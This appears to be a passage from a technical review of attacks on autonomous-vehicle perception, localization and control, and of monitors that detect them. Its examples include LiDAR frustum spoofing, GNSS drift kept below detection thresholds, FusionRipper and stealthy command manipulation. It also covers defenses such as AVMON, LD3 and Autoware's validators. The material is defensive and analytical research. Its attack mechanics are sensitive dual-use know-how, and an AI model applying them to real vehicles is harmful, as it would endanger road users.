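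The example shows why boxes alone are weak evidence. The car ahead stays at the same distance, so its box hardly changes. The box of a pedestrian standing in front of a parked vehicle would hardly change either. Man and colleagues therefore added the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. Detection of informed attackers in CARLA then rose to 99%. In trials with real screens and projectors, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

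PercepGuard looks only for false labels, not for hidden or invented objects. It would also struggle when two classes move alike. A van labeled "car" moves much like a car, and in a traffic jam even a car moves at walking pace.

### Later versions of the motion check

*PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines reasoning about an object's physical attributes, its motion and its relations to other objects to detect false labels.

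A defense from January 2026 connects appearance and motion more closely. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a network that receives each object's image features along with its position, size, speed and acceleration. It separates smooth movement from rapid jitter, because an attack often makes a detected box tremble in a way that a heavy object would not. The network then produces two sets of class probabilities, *V* from appearance and *K* from motion, and measures the conflict between them:

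*E* = Σ (*V* − *K*) × ln(*V* / *K*)

The sum covers all the classes. Suppose the only classes are pedestrian and car, and appearance gives a 90% probability of pedestrian. *E* is 5.36 if motion gives a 2% probability of pedestrian, and 0.08 if it gives 80%. When *E* exceeds a threshold, the defense replaces the appearance-based label with the motion-based one.

On nuScenes, it restored the correct label in 92.1% of cases, up from 86.5% with earlier methods, and cut the added computing time from 42 to 19 milliseconds. Against informed attackers, it restored the correct label in 72.4% of cases, which is a large drop. These figures measure corrected labels, so they are not comparable with PercepGuard's detection rates. Automatic correction also creates a risk, because an attacker who can falsify an object's motion might now change its label too. A safer response would be to keep both labels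 and plan for the more vulnerable road user until the conflict is resolved.

Several of PercepGuard's developers co-wrote *Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls the approach a "universal defense". The approach does not depend on how the attacker produced the error, which is an advantage over looking for known patterns, but it fails if the false object behaves consistently, so "universal" is too strong.

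### False data that still agree

The frustum attack exploits the fact that cameras measure distance poorly. A frustum is the pyramid-shaped region of space that falls inside one box in a camera image. Anything in that region appears in the same direction, whether it is 30 or 40 metres away. If an attacker adds LiDAR points within the frustum of a real car, the camera still shows a car in the right direction, but the LiDAR places it at the wrong distance.

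According to Duke University's *WARNING* (2022), the attack can make a car seem several metres closer or farther away than it is. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it worked against six types of perception system, including three that combined cameras with LiDAR. It also got past CARLO and two other defenses, probably because the real car already blocks the laser in that direction, so the false points appear to have a shadow. A radar would still measure the true distance, as in the 45-metre example, unless the attacker altered its data too.

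An attacker can also use a real object. Khan and Hasan mention earlier work with a 3D-printed object whose shape misled both camera and LiDAR. It was designed to make the driving system fail to detect it and drive into it. As with a misleading pattern on the road, the sensors measured the object accurately, and the errors arose in the software that interpreted their data. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* cites a later experiment in which two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from a real test vehicle's camera, LiDAR and radar perception. The hidden vehicle may still block laser pulses, so a monitor could look for unexplained shadows or for obstacle points that belong to no listed object.

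Khan and Hasan tested a coordinated attack that creates a phantom car or pedestrian. They inserted a picture of the object into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector accepted the phantom as a real object in 342 of 400 KITTI scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians, and the detector's confidence was much higher for cars.

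This result is weaker evidence about real roads than it appears. Khan and Hasan edited recorded data and built no equipment to produce the false signals. A physical attacker would have to synchronize an infrared projection and false LiDAR returns to within tens of milliseconds while the vehicle moved, perhaps in bright sunlight. It is also unclear how much the matching picture contributed to the 85.5%, because a detector may accept a realistic cluster of LiDAR points without it. The edited data also kept all the real LiDAR points, including those behind the phantom, so a shadow check might have exposed the phantom, although an intruder in the vehicle's computers could remove those points.

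### Bending the sensors' view

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues presented a different attack in August 2026. Their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes a perspective-shift attack, which places a transparent film in front of a camera or LiDAR. The film bends light by a fixed angle, so the sensor records real objects as being in the wrong direction. The detector's confidence drops only slightly, so it gives little warning of the attack.

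The team tested the film in a laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees seriously disturbed lane detection and the LiDAR-based estimate of the vehicle's movement, and could send the vehicle into the opposite lane. At 40 metres, a 20-degree shift moves an object almost 14 metres to the side. If the film covers only the camera, comparing its data with the LiDAR's should easily reveal the attack. If the film bends both views by the same angle, the camera and LiDAR data still match, but data from an uncovered radar would not match theirs. The camera and LiDAR would also show the surroundings approaching at an angle while the vehicle's other sensors measured straight travel. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for optical traces of the film and for contradictions in the scene.

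Mirrors produce similar errors without any special film. In work from the same conference, Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested mirrors on a full vehicle running Autoware. A mirror can deflect laser pulses away from a real obstacle, or create a false one by reflecting pulses from something elsewhere. A mirror of 0.18 square metres was enough to create a false object that the software classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence. Such errors led to emergency braking. A camera might seem to confirm the error, since it records the reflection too. Shop windows can also reflect laser pulses, so a monitor will face milder versions of this problem even without an attacker.

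### How far fusion protects a vehicle

Sensor fusion stops many attacks. *What Would Trojans Do?* found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors. The Duke researchers found that ordinary LiDAR spoofing, which does not account for the camera, could not disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attack on one sensor spreads only if its error dominates the fused result. Researchers have tested few published attacks under that condition.

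The argument against relying on fusion is that an attacker does not have to defeat every sensor. *What Would Trojans Do?* identified the LiDAR as a critical component, and the frustum attack shows why. When only the LiDAR measures distance precisely, camera data cannot correct a false LiDAR distance. The single-object attacks also undermine the assumption that different sensors make different mistakes.

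These findings are consistent if the designer counts independent measurements of each quantity rather than sensors. A vehicle with six cameras and one LiDAR has plenty of evidence about an object's direction but may have only one precise measurement of its distance, and a radar would add another. Duke University suggests adding cameras that measure depth, such as stereo pairs, or using data from nearby cars, although those cars' messages may also be false.

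The measurements also have to reach the monitor by separate routes, because an attacker who controls a computer that handles all of them can make them all show a car that is not there.

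## Comparing reported motion with vehicle physics

An attacker who controls the computer that handles all the sensor data can make those data agree, but cannot change how the vehicle responds to its steering and brakes. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves about 1 metre in a tenth of a second, and it cannot jump sideways. A monitor can therefore predict the vehicle's next position and compare it with the position reported by localization. The prediction needs the vehicle's speed, steering angle and acceleration, so the check works best if these measurements reach the monitor by a route the attacker does not control.

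### Predicting the next position

The usual starting point is the bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use this version:

β = arctan(*R* × tan δ / (*F* + *R*))

speed along the road = *v* × cos(ψ + β)

speed across the road = *v* × sin(ψ + β)

turning rate = (*v* / *R*) × sin β

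change in speed per second = *a*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *a* its acceleration, δ the angle of the front wheels and ψ the car's heading relative to the road. *F* and *R* are the distances from the center of mass to the front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction its center of mass moves.

In Khazraei and colleagues' simulated car, *F* is 1.1 metres and *R* is 1.73 metres. Suppose the car is driving straight along the road at 10 metres per second when it steers 2 degrees to the left and brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared. β is then 1.2 degrees. The model predicts that a tenth of a second later, the car will be about 1 metre further along the road and 0.02 metres to the left, its heading will have turned by 0.7 degrees, and its speed will have fallen to 9.86 metres per second. If localization reports a position 0.32 metres to the left, the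 sideways residual is 0.30 metres.

The model leaves out tire slip, wind and the slope of the road. Its errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Most systems therefore correct the prediction regularly with a Kalman filter, which moves the estimate part of the way towards each new measurement. For a single quantity, the filter calculates

new estimate = *x* + *K* × (*z* − *x*), with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

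where *x* is the prediction, *z* is the measurement, and *P* and *R* are the squares of their typical errors (*R* no longer refers to the axle). If the prediction is typically wrong by 0.3 metres and the satellite position by 0.4 metres, *K* is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. The estimate moves 36% of the way towards the satellite position.

### Testing the residual

The chi-squared score compares one residual with its expected size:

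χ² = *r*² / (*P* + *R*)

where *r* = *z* − *x* is the residual. With several quantities, such as position in two directions, the formula becomes χ² = **r**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**r**. Here **r** is the column of residuals, **r**ᵀ is the same numbers written as a row, and **S**⁻¹ is the inverse of **S**, a matrix that holds the residuals' expected variances and how they vary together.

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) gives 3.841 as the usual limit. For a single quantity with normally distributed errors, 5% of ordinary readings exceed it. In the example, *P* + *R* is 0.25, so the limit corresponds to a residual of 0.98 metres. A filter can tolerate losing one good reading in twenty, but a monitor that raised an alarm each time would produce 180 false alarms an hour from a satellite receiver that reports once a second.

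This test treats each reading separately, so it misses small errors that persist. The cumulative sum, often shortened to CUSUM, adds them up:

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

Here, *r*(*k*) is the residual of reading number *k*, and |*r*(*k*)| is its size regardless of sign. *S*(*k*) is the running total before that reading, starting at zero. At each step, the monitor subtracts *b*, an allowance for ordinary error. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long run of good readings from making the total negative, which could let an attacker introduce larger errors later without raising an alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, τ.

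With *b* = 0.1 metres and an alarm above 0.5 metres, two constant residuals give these totals:

| Constant residual | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6, alarm |
| 0.1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger residual triggers the alarm at the sixth step, and the smaller one never does. This version ignores direction, so ordinary errors to the left and right do not cancel out, and *b* must be larger than their average size. Separate totals for left and right would allow a smaller *b*.

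### Drift below the threshold

A stealthy attacker would aim for that constant residual of 0.1 metres. Suppose localization relies on satellite positioning alone, and ten times a second its estimator shifts the position estimate by 20% of the residual. The attacker keeps the false position 0.1 metres to the right of the current estimate. Each reading then moves the estimate 0.02 metres to the right, so it shifts by 0.2 metres per second. The controller steers left to bring the estimated position back to the lane center, so the real vehicle drifts left at the same rate. The vehicle crosses a 0.9-metre lane margin in 4.5 seconds, while the running total stays at zero.

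This case is idealized, since real readings contain noise that uses up part of the allowance and other sensors normally correct the estimate. Still, it shows why a defender must calculate the largest deviation that could go undetected. A monitor that catches every large jump in a test may still miss this drift.

The time the attacker needs is

*T* = *m* / (*n* × *K* × *b*)

where *m* is the margin, *n* the number of readings per second and *K* the share of each residual that the estimator absorbs. Halving *b* to 0.05 metres only doubles the time to 9 seconds. Any *b* above zero leaves room for some drift, because the test limits the distance between each reading and the estimate, and the estimate moves with the attack. To limit the vehicle's distance from its true position, the monitor needs a reference that stays put, such as the painted lane lines.

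### From control invariants to AVMON

The first monitors of this kind protected drones and small robots. Control invariants, a 2018 method, predicted a robot's state from its control commands and compared the prediction with its satellite position. SAVIOR, from 2020, used a more careful physical model with a Kalman filter and a cumulative sum.

SAVIOR did not transfer well to cars. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) adapted it to recorded car data and found that it detected false positions only slightly better than guessing. On a recording with many turns, its bicycle model was wrong by an average of 1.08 metres after one second. This error was larger than the deviation the monitor had to find, since less than 0.5 metres can take a car over the line on a 2.7-metre urban lane. The attacks in SAVIOR's own drone tests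 aimed for much larger deviations, of about 50 metres.

*AVMON* (Abdo, Malek and colleagues, 2024) is designed to reduce that error. Before the vehicle is used, an optimization program tunes the Kalman filter's settings to it. While the vehicle is moving, a small neural network predicts the filter's error, for example in a sharp turn, and AVMON subtracts this from the residual. A final test weights recent residuals more heavily than old ones, which helps it distinguish a lasting change from a brief disturbance.

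The prediction errors in one set of trials, in metres, show how much each step contributed:

| Predictor | Looped track, average | Looped track, largest | Straight track, average | Straight track, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1.77 | 8.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| With tuned settings | 1.06 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| With tuned settings and neural network | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On the straight track, the ordinary filter was already good. Turns caused most of the error, and the neural network removed most of it.

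Abdo and colleagues tested AVMON on a remote-controlled car, on real drone control hardware connected to a flight simulator, and in CARLA. On a ground vehicle, it detected false position offsets of less than 1 metre, while SAVIOR detected only those above 5 metres. On the drone, AVMON detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1%; SAVIOR would have needed a rate above 30% to detect as many. AVMON took 4.1 ms per cycle on the car's small computer.

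These results are a clear improvement over SAVIOR, but none of them comes from a full-size car. The network learns only the conditions in its training data, and Abdo and colleagues expect it to be less accurate in completely new ones. AVMON allowed smaller deviations than SAVIOR did when attacks were kept just below the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that this only slows an attacker, but they hope it gives a slower, independent check, perhaps using roadside equipment, enough time to find the drift.

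### Comparing estimated motion with the camera image

A monitor can also measure the vehicle's motion from its camera, without modeling tires or steering. This technique, called visual odometry, estimates the camera's movement from the way points shift between images. Xu, Deng and Zhang, three of PhyScout's developers, used it to extend their earlier method in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025.

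Like PhyScout, the method predicts where points from earlier images should appear in the next one and measures the average error. The prediction uses the vehicle's estimated motion, so false motion data increase the error. In a simulated attack that shifted the reported sideways position, the error reached 132, above the threshold of 40.

An attack on the satellite position may leave the motion data unchanged, so the image error can stay normal. A second rule therefore raises an alarm when the image error is low but the reported position changes abruptly. (The paper prints the inequality for the position change backwards, but its text makes the meaning clear.) The method also checks for hidden and mislabeled objects, much as PhyScout does.

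Xu and colleagues report that the method detected 99.5% of attacks, with average delays of 64 to 82 ms depending on the type of attack. As in the PhyScout tests, they ran Apollo 7.0 with CARLA and altered the messages between components. They ran each combination of attack and conditions only ten times, so the 99.5% is less precise than it looks. The method detected no attacks in fog, partly because the software could not find stable points in the images. On highways, few points stayed stable at high speed, and the method raised false alarms.

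The researchers tested false positions only in simulation. Their trials with a real robot covered altered signs and hidden obstacles. The simulated attack also changed the position by a large amount over ten frames, which suits a rule that detects abrupt changes. A drift of 0.02 metres per reading would probably pass, and the researchers did not test an informed attacker.

### Position spoofing against fused localization

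In the idealized case, the estimator had only one source of position. In 2020, Apollo's localization combined three sources: satellite positions once a second, LiDAR map matching five times a second, and inertial data 200 times a second. Engineers generally expected combining sources this way to defeat satellite spoofing, in which an attacker overpowers the real signals with false ones.

Shen, Won and colleagues tested this by searching for the most damaging series of ten false positions. On a simulated drive with no sensor noise, the largest error was 0.076 metres. The first false position could move the estimate by at most 0.06 metres, and five LiDAR readings then corrected it before the next false position arrived. On a real four-minute recording, the error stayed below 0.895 metres, the deviation that would take a car off a local road, in 76% of the ten-second windows. But in 14% of the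 windows the error could exceed 2 metres, and in all of these it grew exponentially.

The researchers call this the take-over effect. It occurs mainly when both the filter and the LiDAR matching are unusually uncertain. According to the formulas for *K* and χ², the filter's uncertainty helps the attacker in two ways: each false position can be further off, and the filter follows it more closely. In the earlier example, if the filter's typical error rises from 0.3 to 1.2 metres, the largest residual that passes the chi-squared test grows from 0.98 to about 2.5 metres, and the share of each residual that the filter absorbs rises from 36% to 90%.

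Eventually the filter rejects correct LiDAR readings. Suppose the attack has pulled the estimate 1 metre away from the true position. The filter's estimate of its own typical error has fallen back to 0.3 metres, and the LiDAR's typical error is 0.1 metres. A correct LiDAR position now has a chi-squared score of 1² / (0.09 + 0.01) = 10, far above the threshold of 3.841, so the filter discards the reading that would have corrected its estimate.

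FusionRipper, the attack that Shen, Won and colleagues built on this effect, adds a small constant error to the satellite position until the target vehicle's movement shows that the filter has become vulnerable, then increases the error rapidly. The attacker follows the target in another car and tracks its position. On six recorded drives, with the best settings for each drive and up to two minutes per attempt, at least 97% of attempts produced enough error to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% enough to put it in the oncoming lane. With settings the attacker had worked out in advance, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%.

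These figures come from recordings and an old version of Apollo, so they do not measure the success rate against a current vehicle. The mechanism applies more widely because many localization systems use the same kind of filter. During the attack, the filter rejects one LiDAR position after another while accepting satellite positions that are normally less accurate, and a monitor could look for this pattern. Roadworks or an outdated map could cause the same pattern, so it would justify further checks but not prove an attack.

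### Checking position against lane lines

Three years later, Shen, Luo and colleagues proposed LD3, a defense that uses lane lines as the fixed reference. LD3 looks up the reported position on the map to find how far the vehicle should be from the lane center. It also uses the lane lines in the camera image to measure that distance. The difference between the two is the residual, which LD3 tests with a cumulative sum about 20 times a second.

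In normal driving, the two distances always differed by less than 0.6 metres, so the researchers set *b* to 0.6 and the threshold τ to 0.1. If an attack moves the vehicle 0.8 metres to the left while localization still places it in the centre, the first reading raises the total to 0.2 and triggers an alarm. If the shift is 0.65 metres, the total grows by 0.05 per reading and passes the threshold on the third.

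Unlike the earlier residual, this one keeps growing as the vehicle drifts, because the lane lines do not move with the false position. An attacker can maintain a constant deviation of up to 0.6 metres indefinitely without being detected, or briefly reach almost 0.7 metres, but any larger deviation raises an alarm unless the lane detector is also wrong.

LD3 detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks on recorded drives, with no false alarms. The recordings include local roads, highways and snowy roads, at average speeds of 9.5 to 26.3 metres per second. On average, LD3 detected the attack before the deviation reached 0.5 metres. However, as with PhyScout, the researchers chose the settings that worked best on these recordings. They also had to calculate what the lane detector would have reported during an attack, because the car in the recordings never left its lane.

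They then calculated the worst case. If the attacker struck when the lane detector was wrong in a direction that helped the attack, the undetected deviation could reach 1.29 metres, well past the lane line and just under the 1.3 metres they define as a successful attack on a local road. They put the probability of such a large detection error at 0.3%, or about once every 17 seconds at 20 readings a second if the errors were independent. The attacker would still have to know when such an error was occurring and change the fused position instantly. That is unrealistic for someone transmitting false satellite signals from another car, but less so for an intruder in the vehicle's software.

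Narrow roads are a more ordinary problem. Shen, Luo and colleagues note that a deviation of less than 0.5 metres can take a car out of a 2.7-metre lane, but their settings would never detect a steady deviation of that size. Lowering *b* to detect it would require a more accurate lane detector.

After detecting an attack, the vehicle also has to change how it steers. On one highway recording, more than 75% of the attacks still succeeded when the vehicle braked but kept steering by the false position. LD3 instead combines the two estimates of lane position while the vehicle brakes, giving less weight to the one that shows the larger deviation. With this method, every vehicle in the recordings stopped inside its lane. In a parking lot test at up to 4 metres per second, a full-size vehicle using LD3 stopped within 0.1 metres of the lane center. The lane lines in this test came from the map rather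 than a camera, so the result supports the stopping method but not the lane detection.

LD3 does not work where there are no lane markings, for example at many junctions. FusionRipper's attacker can rarely exploit this, because they cannot choose where the filter becomes vulnerable. Only 15 of 1,813 possible attacks reached their goal entirely in unmarked areas. LD3's more serious limitation is that lane lines reveal only sideways errors. If the reported position is 5 metres too far back along the same lane, the distance to the lane centre is unchanged, but the vehicle could drive past a stop line.

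Other references can cover some of these gaps. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes earlier work that compared satellite positions with mobile and Wi-Fi signals or with secured roadside equipment. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes receivers with several antennas, which measure the direction of each signal. This can reveal a single transmitter, because all its false signals come from one place, while real satellites are spread across the sky. Slow drift is still an active research problem. The first paper and the related *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) both describe methods that look for disagreement between satellite position and vehicle motion that builds up over time.

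### When no detector can work

An attacker who can alter the camera images as well as the position data could also shift the lane lines. Khazraei and colleagues asked whether any detector, however well designed, could catch such an attacker. They proved that under certain conditions the answer is effectively no. Their main assumptions are:

- The attacker knows how the vehicle moves and can alter all the data that reach the controller and the detector, including the images.
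- In normal driving, the controller quickly returns the vehicle to the lane center after a disturbance.
- Without corrections from the controller, a small error keeps growing. A car that points slightly to the left, for instance, moves further and further left.
- Sensor noise is random and normally distributed, and the error in perception stays within a fixed limit near the lane center.

The proof treats the vehicle's true position as the sum of the position reported in the altered data and a hidden offset. The offset grows exactly as an uncorrected error would under the vehicle's physics. The controller responds only to the altered data and keeps the reported position near the lane center. The detector therefore receives data that look like a normal drive, with normal noise and physically correct motion, while the real vehicle leaves the lane.

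Khazraei and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε. If ε is 0.1, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 15% of attacks. They measure the difference between normal and attacked data by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. An attack is ε-stealthy if

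*D* ≤ ln(1 / (1 − ε²))

For ε = 0.1, *D* must be at most about 0.01. The attacker can bring *D* close to zero by starting with a tiny offset and letting it grow.

The researchers simulated a car driving at 25 metres per second with a camera and a heading sensor. The initial offset in heading was 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees. In their model, this offset moves the car sideways at 2.5 centimetres per second (25 × 0.001), so the car would cross a 0.9-metre margin in about 36 seconds. The researchers set a chi-squared detector and a cumulative-sum detector to a 5% false-alarm rate. Over 1,000 runs, neither raised more alarms during the attack than before it.

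A controller that corrects errors quickly can therefore help the attacker, because it also quickly removes the small disturbance at the start of the attack that might otherwise reveal it. Less accurate perception would make the attack harder to hide, but it would also make the vehicle drive worse in normal use.

The theorems give conditions under which a hidden attack exists. They do not show that a vehicle outside those conditions is safe, or that an attacker could produce the necessary images in practice. If the vehicle's motion is strongly nonlinear, the attacker also needs a good estimate of the true position, or must accept a greater risk of detection to cause a larger deviation.

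A designer can most easily break the assumption that the attacker controls all the data. The simulated detector had only the camera and the heading sensor, and the attack altered both. A separate position measurement that the attacker could not alter would gradually diverge from the altered data. A measurement accurate to 0.1 metres would expose the drift well before the car had moved 0.9 metres. But if its errors were typically 2 metres and changed only slowly, the car could leave its lane before the difference became noticeable.

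## Comparing the scene, the plan and the control commands

A vehicle with accurate sensors and a correct position estimate can still drive into a stopped car if an attacker has altered its plan or its brake command. A monitor can look for such changes by comparing the plan with the perceived scene, the control commands with the plan, and the vehicle's motion with the commands.

### Three simple tests

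The vehicle is again travelling at 10 metres per second towards a car stopped 40 metres ahead. To stop *g* metres short of an obstacle at distance *d*, it needs a steady deceleration of

*a* = *v*² / (2 × (*d* − *g*))

where *v* is its speed. With a 5-metre gap, this is 10² / (2 × 35), or 1.43 metres per second squared. The scene–plan test checks that the trajectory ends at least 5 metres before the nearest obstacle in its path and that the brakes can deliver the deceleration. It should also work in reverse: if the plan brings the vehicle to a halt, the scene should contain a reason, such as an obstacle or a red light.

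The plan–command test compares the commanded deceleration with the planned deceleration. Small differences are normal, because a controller brakes a little harder than planned when the vehicle is going slightly too fast. The test also checks whether the vehicle's sideways distance from the planned path exceeds a limit.

The command–motion test is a residual test, like those for localization. It compares the measured deceleration with the command from a moment earlier, since brakes take time to respond. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 metres per second squared, so the monitor has to allow for slopes.

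In this invented example, the monitor raises an alarm if the plan leaves a gap of less than 4.5 metres, or if two decelerations that should match differ by more than 0.3 metres per second squared. The car's true distance is 40 metres in every case.

| What the attacker changes | Perceived distance | Planned stopping distance | Planned deceleration | Commanded | Measured | Test that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
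| Nothing | 40 m | 35 m | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.40 | None |
| The plan | 40 m | 45 m | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 | Scene–plan |
| The brake command | 40 m | 35 m | 1.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Plan–command |
| The brakes' response | 40 m | 35 m | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.50 | Command–motion |
| The perceived scene | 45 m | 40 m | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | None |

When the attacker changes the plan, the command or the brakes, the failed test shows roughly where the change occurred. If the attacker changes the scene instead, all three tests pass, because the planner responds correctly to a false distance and every later component follows its plan. This would happen with the ghost vehicle that Zhang and colleagues traced.

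### Autoware's validators

Autoware checks plans and commands in separate programs. The Autoware Foundation's *Planning Validator* page lists four plugins, which check a trajectory's age and shape and look for possible collisions at intersections and with vehicles behind. In Autoware 2.0, the validator also runs when a learned planner makes the trajectory, according to Autoware's planning page.

A second program compares the controller's output and the vehicle's motion with the plan. The table lists some default limits from the Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Checker* and *Control Validator* pages. The foundation notes that its list of control checks may not match the latest code.

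| What Autoware checks | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Planned acceleration or braking | 9.8 m/s² |
| Difference between planned and current speed | 100 m/s |
| Vehicle's sideways distance from the plan | 100 m |
| Sideways shift between one plan and the next | 0.5 m |
| Length of the plan | Enough to stop at 5 m/s², with a 2 m margin |
| Distance between the controller's predicted path and the plan | 1.0 m |
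| Measured speed | 20% plus 2 m/s above the target |
| Distance past the planned stopping point | 0.8 m |

Some of these limits catch only absurd values. The speed check allows a difference of 100 metres per second (360 km/h), so it is effectively off until an engineer sets a tighter limit. The shift limit is much stricter, but a plan that moves 0.4 metres sideways at each update would still pass, and after five updates (half a second) it would be 2 metres from where it started.

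The length check requires about 8 metres of trajectory at 10 metres per second (10² / (2 × 5), minus the margin). A smooth trajectory straight through the stopped car would easily pass. None of the four plugins is specifically for a stopped car ahead on an open road, so other programs, such as emergency braking, have to handle that case. Autoware's control page also describes a gate that limits abnormal commands, such as a sudden steering change.

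The control validator might also miss the weakened brakes in the example. Its page lists an offset of 0.8 and a scale of 0.2 for acceleration errors. If these combine as they do in the speed limit, a command of 1.43 metres per second squared allows an error of about 1.09, so a measured deceleration of 0.5 would pass.

Another check would catch the problem later. It estimates where the car would stop if it braked at 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, and reports an error if that point is more than 1 metre beyond the planned stop. In the example, this happens after about 27 metres, at 8.5 metres per second. The car is then 13 metres away and needs 9 to make an emergency stop, so the warning comes just in time if full braking is still available, but too late if the attacker has weakened the brakes themselves.

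Comparing paths has a different weakness. The controller supplies the predicted path, so an attacker who takes over the controller could publish a harmless prediction alongside a harmful command. A monitor can avoid this by calculating its own prediction from the command, for example with the bicycle model.

When the planning validator detects an invalid trajectory, by default it reports the error but still passes the trajectory on unchanged. The check for sudden shifts has its own setting. The documentation describes the alternatives inconsistently, but one appears to be a gentle stop at 1 metre per second squared. From 10 metres per second, that would take at least 50 metres and would not save the vehicle in the example.

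### Harmful commands within the limits

A command to accelerate can be within a fixed limit and still be dangerous in the current situation. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues demonstrated this in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) with OpenPilot, open-source software that steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while a human supervises. In simulation, they altered OpenPilot's commands only in situations where the altered command would be dangerous, and kept the values within OpenPilot's own limits.

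Of 1,440 simulated attacks, 1,201 (83.4%) caused a hazard such as following too closely or leaving the lane. OpenPilot gave no alert in 1,197 of these. Attacks with random timing caused hazards in only 39.8% of runs, even though they used somewhat larger values. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the OpenPilot version is old and the simulation left out emergency braking and other protections in the car.

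A monitor can use the same knowledge of dangerous situations for defense. One of Zhou and colleagues' rules concerns headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. Accelerating is unsafe if the headway is below a limit of 2 to 3 seconds and the gap is closing. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind a slower one, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. A command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared therefore breaks this rule, even though it is within OpenPilot's limit of 2. Other rules cover steering towards a lane edge less than 0.1 metres away and braking at speed when the road ahead is clear.

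The attack also altered the command after the controller had issued it, so the actuators received a different command from the one the controller sent. A monitor that reads only the controller's output would miss this change, but one that also reads the command on the CAN bus could detect it. The monitor would have to act quickly, because attacks that steered the car to the right caused a hazard after 1.4 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds the simulated driver took to react.

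### Planners that stop without a reason

An attacker can also make a vehicle useless without crashing it. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for planners that stop or abandon a maneuver because of harmless objects. Their tool, PlanFuzz, generated scenes with objects such as cardboard boxes beside the road and parked bicycles. It used "planning invariants", rules that define when the planner should carry on, such as when every added object is off the road.

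PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop.

One flaw, in Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, came from a safety margin that was too wide. The planner kept 0.4 metres away from every stationary object and needed 2.11 metres for the vehicle itself. If boxes stood just outside the lines on both sides of a 2.7-metre lane, the planner subtracted 0.4 metres twice, which left 1.9 metres, and treated the lane as blocked.

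Comparing sensors would not reveal the problem, because the boxes are real. The plan stops the vehicle safely before them and the vehicle follows the plan, so only the reverse scene–plan test, which checks whether the scene contains a reason to stop, could find it. A monitor could apply a planning invariant while the vehicle drives and report any long stop where the lane is wide enough to pass and no traffic rule requires stopping. It should not make the vehicle move forward on that evidence alone, since the planner may have responded to information the monitor lacks.

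These Apollo releases are old, and nobody outside the companies knows how common such flaws are in commercial vehicles. Wan and colleagues cite a video in which traffic cones held up a Waymo vehicle for more than ten minutes. They suspect a planning flaw but could not confirm it.

### A simple checker for a complex planner

Modern perception and planning software is too complex for engineers to prove that it always works. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha proposed for control systems, therefore pairs the complex software with a much simpler checker. The complex software normally drives, and the checker takes over when the vehicle approaches an unsafe state. The *Trajectory Supervisor Module Documentation* describes a related open-source tool that independently rates the safety of a planner's trajectories while the vehicle is running.

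In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to missed obstacles. They reviewed four fatal crashes in which the driving software had failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. Their checker groups LiDAR points into obstacles by geometry alone. It does not classify the obstacles, because a vehicle can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. If the main software misses an obstacle that the vehicle might hit, the checker makes the vehicle brake.

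The algorithm is simple enough for engineers to calculate what it will detect. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is certain to be found if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The checker is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.4 metres high from 30 metres away. If the vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, it can stop within 30 metres from up to about 16 metres per second (59 km/h). The smallest obstacle that matters therefore sets a safe top speed. On a small computer, the detection algorithm took 40 ms per scan and used one processor core.

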